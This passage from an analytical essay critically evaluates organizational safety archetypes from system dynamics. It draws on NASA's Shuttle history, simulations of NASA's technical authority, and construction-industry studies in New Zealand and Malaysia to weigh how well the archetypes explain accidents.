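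That answers the objection about wording, but the remedy is still flawed because both versions of the archetype refer to "the fundamental problem", as if each accident had only one. The pressure on the maintenance crew may come from a budget cut, and the cut from a fall in ticket sales caused by an earlier accident. Investigators can stop at a convenient systemic factor just as they can at a convenient event. In a feedback loop, every factor is both a cause and an effect, so looking for the deepest one makes little sense. It is more useful to ask which changes would stop the loop from producing the same symptoms, and there may be several.

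### Rewards for reporting few incidents

An organization can also make its safety record look better without becoming safer. In the variant on incident reporting schemes, managers want workers to take more care, so they reward those who report the fewest incidents. Workers can earn the reward by being careful or by not reporting incidents that occur. If they leave incidents unreported, managers believe safety is improving and see less need to work on it.

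Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year and its workers report 80 percent of them. After the reward begins, they report only 40 percent, and because the company investigates fewer incidents, the true number rises to 120. Reported incidents fall from 80 to 48, so managers see a 40 percent improvement even though actual incidents have risen by 20 percent.

Marais and Leveson recommend rewarding people for reporting incidents instead. As evidence that reporting schemes can reduce safety, they cite a study of the construction industry, Levitt and Parker's *Reducing Construction Accidents* (1976). Leveson later describes the result more strongly, writing that fewer incidents were reported but serious accidents increased. Levitt and Parker's own summary mentions neither result. They interviewed top managers and safety directors at 23 firms, and advise top managers to consider each project's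 accident rate when deciding field managers' pay and promotion. This would give field managers good reason to hide accidents, so the study is an odd one to cite for the archetype.

Later research on construction supports the plant example better than the claim about rewards. *Safety, incentives, and the reporting of work-related injuries among union carpenters* (2012) surveyed 1,020 apprentices. Fewer than half said workers on their current site reported injuries all or most of the time. Reporting was half as common where employers disciplined workers for being injured. Otherwise, the researchers found little evidence of a link between incentive programmes and reporting.

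Some evidence even suggests that rewards work. Goodrum and Gangwar (2004) surveyed 165 construction firms for *Safety Incentives*. Firms with incentive programmes had 1.45 injuries causing lost working time per 200,000 hours worked (roughly a year's work for 100 people), compared with 4.99 at the other firms. For all injuries needing more than first aid, the rates were 4.20 and 5.46, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If workers were hiding injuries to win prizes, the gap should be widest for minor injuries, which are easier to hide, but it was wider for injuries that kept people off work.

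These figures don't prove that the rewards prevented injuries. Firms with programmes did almost five times as much business on average, and larger firms may be safer for other reasons. Lost-time injuries fell between 1999 and 2001 at firms with programmes and rose at the others, but a broader measure based on insurance claims improved no faster at firms with programmes. Still, rewards clearly don't always hide more injuries than they prevent. Goodrum and Gangwar also describe programmes that reward workers for attending training or suggesting improvements, which gives them no reason to hide an injury.

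The workshop paper classes reporting schemes under eroding safety, because workers replace the goal of being safe with the goal of reporting few incidents. Marais's thesis classes them under fixing symptoms, because the number of reported incidents falls while the causes remain. Their diagrams are almost the same. One set of loops can therefore fit more than one archetype, so a count of how often each archetype occurs would partly reflect the analyst's choices.

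The choice of archetype also matters because the archetypes have different remedies. The remedy recommended for eroding goals is an outside standard. In a reporting scheme, that could mean a government limit on reported incidents, which would give companies another reason to hide them.

### The vicious cycle of bureaucracy

When safety is poor, managers often respond with more rules and closer supervision. Employees may react by becoming apathetic, alienated or even subversive, and they pass on less useful information about how the system is behaving. Safety doesn't improve, and managers who don't know why add more rules. In Marais's thesis, which describes this archetype in detail, the reinforcing loop slows only when managers run out of new controls to impose. By then the organization is so bound by rules and so apathetic that even a good change is hard to make.

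The idea comes from the sociology of organizations. Robert Merton had described how officials come to treat following the rules as a goal in itself, and Michael Masuch had described how people in organizations bring about the results they are trying to avoid. Marais, Saleh and Leveson recommend reducing the bureaucracy. Managers may try recognition programmes and social events instead, but the three think these work less well because the rules that caused the apathy remain.

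Marais illustrates the harm with a team that Morton Thiokol set up before the Challenger accident to investigate O-ring erosion. Administrative delays and uncooperative managers slowed the team's work. The case shows that bureaucracy can keep engineers from solving a known and dangerous problem. But it isn't an example of the cycle, because Marais gives no evidence that Thiokol had added procedures in response to earlier safety problems, or that alienated employees had stopped passing on information.

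NASA's history fits a little better. Professional administrators rose from about 6 percent of its staff in 1961 to about 18 percent in 1991. Marais writes that political oversight increased after the Apollo and Shuttle accidents and that NASA needed more administrators to deal with it, which may have made further accidents more likely. But she gives other reasons for the growth, including more complex programmes and greater use of contractors. NASA's cuts after the Moon landings also fell mainly on clerical and technical staff, which would have raised the administrators' share even if their number had stayed the same.

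The archetype also conflicts with the advice to remedy eroding goals with an outside standard that inspectors enforce, because here rules and inspections cause the trouble. For example, the commission that investigated the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant criticized the US nuclear regulator because its many regulations led companies to concentrate on compliance instead of safety.

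A distinction that Marais mentions only in a footnote could reconcile the two. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys distinguish enabling bureaucracy, whose rules help people do their work well, from coercive bureaucracy, whose rules force them to comply. A checklist that pilots find useful is enabling, while a procedure that maintenance workers see as a punishment is coercive. Marais's diagram combines both kinds in a single variable, "formalization", so according to the diagram the checklist should alienate pilots as much as the procedure alienates maintenance workers. If each kind had its own variable, only coercive rules would feed the cycle, and an organization could keep strict safety standards while letting workers help write the procedures for meeting them. Marais mentions a nuclear plant, North Anna, where workers initiated changes to procedures.

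## From diagrams to accident analysis, and how well the patterns hold up

An archetype is too general to use as it stands. Before anyone can check whether "formalization" is rising at a chemical plant, an analyst has to decide which rules and inspections the word covers there. Marais writes that organizations get the most value from the archetypes by tailoring them to their own problems, and that they can also construct new ones. Her NASA examples suggest four steps:

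1. Choose the archetype whose course of events looks most like the organization's history.
2. Replace the general variables with the organization's own, and drop any links that don't apply.
3. Look for missing loops by asking what else raises or lowers each variable.
4. Find a link that someone could weaken, break or add.

Marais's diagram of NASA's growing bureaucracy is a short example. In place of apathetic employees, it has political oversight that grows after each accident, and the extra administration makes it harder for engineers to raise and solve problems. She notices that several things make bureaucracy grow, but no arrow with a minus sign leads into it. Either the diagram is missing a loop or the analyst has found a place to intervene, for example by giving every new reporting requirement an expiry date.

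### Why NASA declared the Shuttle operational so early

The complacency archetype doesn't explain why NASA declared the Shuttle operational after only four flights. Marais's thesis has a diagram of this decision, "Going Operational", which adds money as a cause.

In the early 1980s NASA didn't know how much funding it would get, and Europe's Ariane rocket had begun to compete with it for launches. Marais adds that organizations become less comfortable with uncertainty as they age. A space station would bring guaranteed funding for years, but NASA could not expect approval for one without a reliable, operational Shuttle. In the resulting balancing loop, uncertain funding pushes NASA from research toward routine operations, which helps the space station win approval, which makes funding more predictable.

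The shift to operations also set off three loops that reduced safety. In one of them, routine flights were less exciting than Moon landings, so the public lost interest, politicians gave space a lower priority, and funding became smaller and less certain. That gave NASA more reason to present itself as a dependable operator. Marais labels this loop reinforcing in the diagram and balancing in the text. The diagram is right, because NASA ended up with more of the uncertainty it was trying to escape.

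In the loop called "safe enough", people who believed the Shuttle was safe saw less need to pay for testing and safety work. In "accidents will happen", managers stopped thinking of the Shuttle as an experimental vehicle, although many lower-level employees still knew the risks. Marais describes this loop as balancing, presumably because an accident reminds managers that spaceflight is dangerous.

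She recommends no remedy for this diagram, but the loops suggest some. Congress could have promised funding several years ahead, so that NASA had less to gain from declaring the Shuttle "operational". NASA could also have tied its safety budget to the number of flights completed, regardless of the Shuttle's declared status. An analyst who stopped at the complacency archetype would probably recommend monitoring risk more closely, which would not remove NASA's financial reason for making the declaration early.

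Marais says her NASA diagrams are "not intended to be a complete explanation". She chose situations where feedback made matters worse, and took her material from Howard McCurdy's history of NASA and the reports on the two Shuttle accidents. She doesn't measure public interest or political priority, so the feedback loop that includes them is plausible but untested.

The thesis has similar diagrams for rivalry between NASA's centres and for cost-cutting in the Shuttle's design. Centres that compete for work trust each other less and withhold information about problems, and the blame that follows an accident reduces trust further. NASA compromised on the design to save money, but some compromises made the Shuttle more complex and therefore more expensive, which created pressure for further compromises.

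### Why the diagrams can't show which loop will dominate

Another archetype in the thesis, the "short-term performance trap", shows how much a causal loop diagram leaves out. When performance falls short of its target, managers can close the gap quickly by cutting corners, or slowly by improving safety, which prevents accidents that stop work. Both approaches take staff time. A reinforcing loop strengthens whichever approach is ahead. Cutting corners leads to more incidents, which leave less time for safety work, while safety work prevents incidents, which frees time for more safety work.

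The following illustration is not from the thesis. Suppose that a maintenance crew has 100 hours a week. It spends *F* hours on repairs and the rest on preventing breakdowns, and it needs 40 hours of prevention to keep the number of breakdowns steady. Each hour below 40 adds half an hour to the weekly repairs by the following month, and each hour above 40 removes half an hour:

*F*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*t*) + (*F*(*t*) − 60)/2

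The same causal loop diagram can describe a crew that is escaping the trap and one that is falling into it. A crew that starts with 58 hours of repairs a week is down to 37 after six months, while a crew that starts with 62 is up to 83.

Marais, Saleh and Leveson argue that the loop usually favours cutting corners, because the gains come sooner than the harm. They may well be right, but it depends on how strong and how fast each effect is, which the diagram doesn't show.

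### Simulating NASA's safety decisions

Leveson's group reached this limit when it studied the Columbia accident. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) started with a simple causal loop diagram in which successful launches raised expectations and therefore the pressure to launch, while budget cuts and complacency reduced safety work. When they turned the diagram into a simulation, risk rose and fell in long waves, increasing unnoticed while the programme looked successful. They concluded that NASA should examine safety carefully at those times. The model was too simple for them to learn much more from it, so they built a larger one from nine smaller models, covering matters such as the Shuttle's age, the launch rate, safety staffing and learning from incidents.

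One experiment varied how much work NASA contracted out. In the simulation, more contracting made little difference to risk until NASA could no longer integrate and oversee its contractors' work, after which risk rose steeply. Marais had drawn contracting as a reinforcing loop, in which NASA hands over technical work, loses the ability to do it, and so has to hand over more. From that loop, one might expect risk to climb as contracting increases, with no such threshold.

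NASA then asked the group to help assess its new Independent Technical Authority, a network of senior engineers with their own budget and management chain. NASA had introduced the authority to improve safety decisions. Dulac and colleagues ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying their assumptions about the authority by up to 30 percent in either direction.

In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness declined as people came to see safety as a solved problem, and then levelled off. In the remaining runs, its effectiveness rose quickly and then collapsed. Accidents became frequent and NASA put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make a real difference. The 75 percent figure depends on the range of assumptions the modellers chose to try, so it is not the chance that the real authority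 would succeed.

The simulation also suggested which measures of risk an organization should monitor, something the complacency archetype does not specify. In the simulation, waivers of safety requirements accumulated only when risk was already rising fast, too late to serve as a warning. The same happened before the Challenger accident, when Mulloy waived the O-ring constraint six times, all in the final year. The number of problems under investigation responded sooner. Dulac and colleagues thought the authority's ability to recruit the best engineers was another promising early sign, because employees quickly notice which jobs have lost their prestige.

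"Archetypes for Organizational Safety" also describes an investigation loop that changes from balancing to reinforcing, although its variables stay the same. At first, when more problems come in, staff investigate more of them and the backlog shrinks. Once staff have no time to spare, they rush their investigations, their solutions work less well, and more problems come in. An analyst who had labelled the loop "B" (balancing) when the authority was new would still expect the backlog to correct itself.

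These findings are about a model. Dulac and colleagues checked that each part of it behaved sensibly by itself, but acknowledged that the warning signs still needed testing on the real organization.

### Schedule pressure and the cost of rework

The 2005 paper left building simulations from safety archetypes to future work. Two years later, in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models*, Dulac, Owens and colleagues modeled the NASA directorate responsible for developing new spacecraft to explore the Moon and Mars. They took some of the model's loops from Marais and Leveson's workshop paper. They also interviewed 44 people at four NASA sites and added public data on budgets and staffing. The model has seven parts, ranging from Congress and the White House down to the engineers and safety analysts.

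In the experiment, managers compare the work completed with the work planned and apply pressure in proportion to the gap. The modellers varied the strength of this response from 0 to 10, and did the same for managers' pressure to finish safety analyses on time.

In the model, strong schedule pressure changed the completion time by less than 2 percent but made the finished system much less safe. Pressure makes people work faster but also exhausts them, so they make mistakes that someone has to correct. Hurried managers also give safety analyses a lower priority, so the analyses arrive too late to influence the design. When managers gave safety a high priority, risk fell, and so did costs, because engineers had less work to redo.

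That result partly supports Marais's view that safety and performance stop conflicting in the long run. But costs also fell when schedule pressure was high and safety priority was low, because development ended sooner, though the resulting system was unsafe. A manager who looked only at costs would have no reason to avoid this more dangerous approach.

Neither simulation is independent evidence for the archetypes. The modellers put in the loops that they and NASA's staff believed in, including some from the archetypes. The results show what would happen if those loops were real and about as strong as the modellers assumed.

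A detailed model can also inspire too much confidence. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the more easily people may take passing it as proof that the system is safe. They also ask whether STAMP can be as useful for AI systems as it has been in other fields, and whether it needs to change, because developers often specify an AI system's behaviour through examples instead of step-by-step rules. They don't discuss the archetypes.

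Researchers in this field now usually use simulation. Of the 63 articles on system dynamics and safety that Shire and colleagues reviewed, only 22 percent relied on causal loop diagrams alone. Diagrams are still useful when time and money are short, and researchers have used them to look for archetypes on building sites.

### Construction sites in New Zealand and Malaysia

If a pattern is an archetype, researchers should be able to find it in organizations that its authors did not pick. Two studies of construction make a similar test, but with a different set of patterns from the six in "Archetypes for Organizational Safety".

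Guo, Yiu and González (2015) interviewed 22 people in New Zealand, including government inspectors, clients, safety managers and auditors. They derived eight archetypes specific to construction, on subjects such as incentive programmes, small businesses, the conflict between production and safety, and blaming workers. They accepted that other researchers would have to look for these patterns in other cultures before calling them truly archetypal.

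Farrand and Carhart (2020), in *Using System Archetypes to identify safety behaviours within the Malaysian construction industry*, studied an industry whose death rate was 2.6 times that of construction in New Zealand. They interviewed seven managers and safety professionals for an average of 45 minutes each, sorted the statements into themes, and joined the themes with arrows. For instance, interviewees said that contractors blame workers for accidents, that blamed workers lose their jobs, that high turnover discourages contractors from training anyone, and that trained people work more safely. Together these statements form a reinforcing loop in which accidents lead to more accidents. The statements did not all come from the same person, so perhaps nobody in the industry sees the whole loop.

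Farrand and Carhart found three structures, which concern a migrant workforce with little training and no common language, companies that put profit first and answer to nobody for accidents, and corrupt and weak regulation. The structure about companies contains the same two loops as New Zealand's "blame on workers" archetype. Blaming workers discourages minor rule-breaking for a while, but it also keeps managers from looking for deeper causes, so accidents increase. "Archetypes for Organizational Safety" gives a very similar example of a plant whose managers respond to breakdowns with discipline. The similarity gives some indirect support to the archetype of unintended side effects, which Farrand and Carhart did not set out to test.

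The Malaysian version has more loops because foreign workers do about 69 percent of the industry's work. Contractors can easily dismiss and replace them, and interviewees repeatedly said that "life is cheap".

Farrand and Carhart contradict themselves about what this means. In their discussion, they say the extra loops prove that the New Zealand patterns are not truly archetypal. In their conclusion, they say that "blame on workers" may be archetypal and that the other differences only suggest that more archetypes exist. The conclusion makes more sense, since an archetype is a simple core to which each organization adds its own details. But if neither extra loops nor absence from a new country counts against an archetype, it is hard to say what evidence would.

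The evidence is also thin. The method normally calls for 20 to 30 interviews, but Farrand and Carhart conducted seven. They chose people who were easy to reach, spoke to no labourers, and already knew the New Zealand archetypes when they began. They could find a familiar pattern in so few interviews, but they could not show that the other seven archetypes were missing.

### Accidents chosen in hindsight

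The construction researchers began with an industry, but Marais, Saleh and Leveson took most of their examples from accidents and worked backwards to the patterns. This makes it hard to tell whether the patterns cause accidents or are common in organizations generally.

Suppose that 100 organizations run hazardous technology and 10 of them have a major accident. Investigators find that 9 of those 10 had become complacent. What this means depends on the 90 organizations that nobody investigated:

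| Complacent organizations among the 90 without accidents | Accident rate among complacent organizations | Accident rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 9 of 90 (10%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 9 | 9 of 18 (50%) | 1 of 82 (about 1%) |

Complacency makes no difference in the first row and is a serious warning sign in the second, but the accident reports would read the same in both cases. This weakness is not limited to the archetypes. Shire and colleagues describe about half of the studies in their review as accident case studies.

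To test the archetypes, researchers would have to study organizations that faced the same pressures and stayed safe. Marais's thesis reviews research on "high reliability organizations", which do dangerous work with few accidents, but her NASA diagrams include no comparison with them. Even a good comparison would be hard to interpret because the archetypes involve delays. If a complacent company has had no accident in ten years, a defender of the archetype can say that one is still coming. Such a company would count as evidence against the archetype only if the archetype set a time limit.

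Farrand and Carhart cite a related criticism of Senge's general archetypes by Caldwell (2012), who argues that Senge can't explain how feedback structures arise and change. The same is true of the safety versions. A diagram can show managers and workers caught in a cycle of punishment and concealment, but not why the cycle took hold at one plant and not at another with the same budget cuts.

The categories are also flexible. Reporting schemes fit more than one archetype, and Marais invites the analyst to construct a new one when none fits. Other researchers keep adding archetypes, as in *Developing safety archetypes of construction industry at project level using system dynamics* (2018). With enough archetypes to choose from, an analyst will find one that fits any accident. A simple check would be to have several analysts independently choose an archetype for the same accident report and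 see how often they agree.

Marais's caveats answer part of this. She says that the archetypes capture the basic characteristics of some of the most common ways in which risk changes, and the journal article calls its six an initial set. If they are prompts for an investigator, overlap does little harm, because someone who applies two archetypes to a reporting scheme may get two ideas for fixing it. But Marais, Saleh and Leveson also say that these patterns often lead to accidents. That is a claim about frequency, and calling the set a starting point doesn't support it.

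The simulation of the technical authority is closer to a fair test because its prediction doesn't depend on choosing an accident first. If the model is right, the authority should have trouble recruiting the best engineers before risk starts to rise, and NASA's personnel records could show whether it did.
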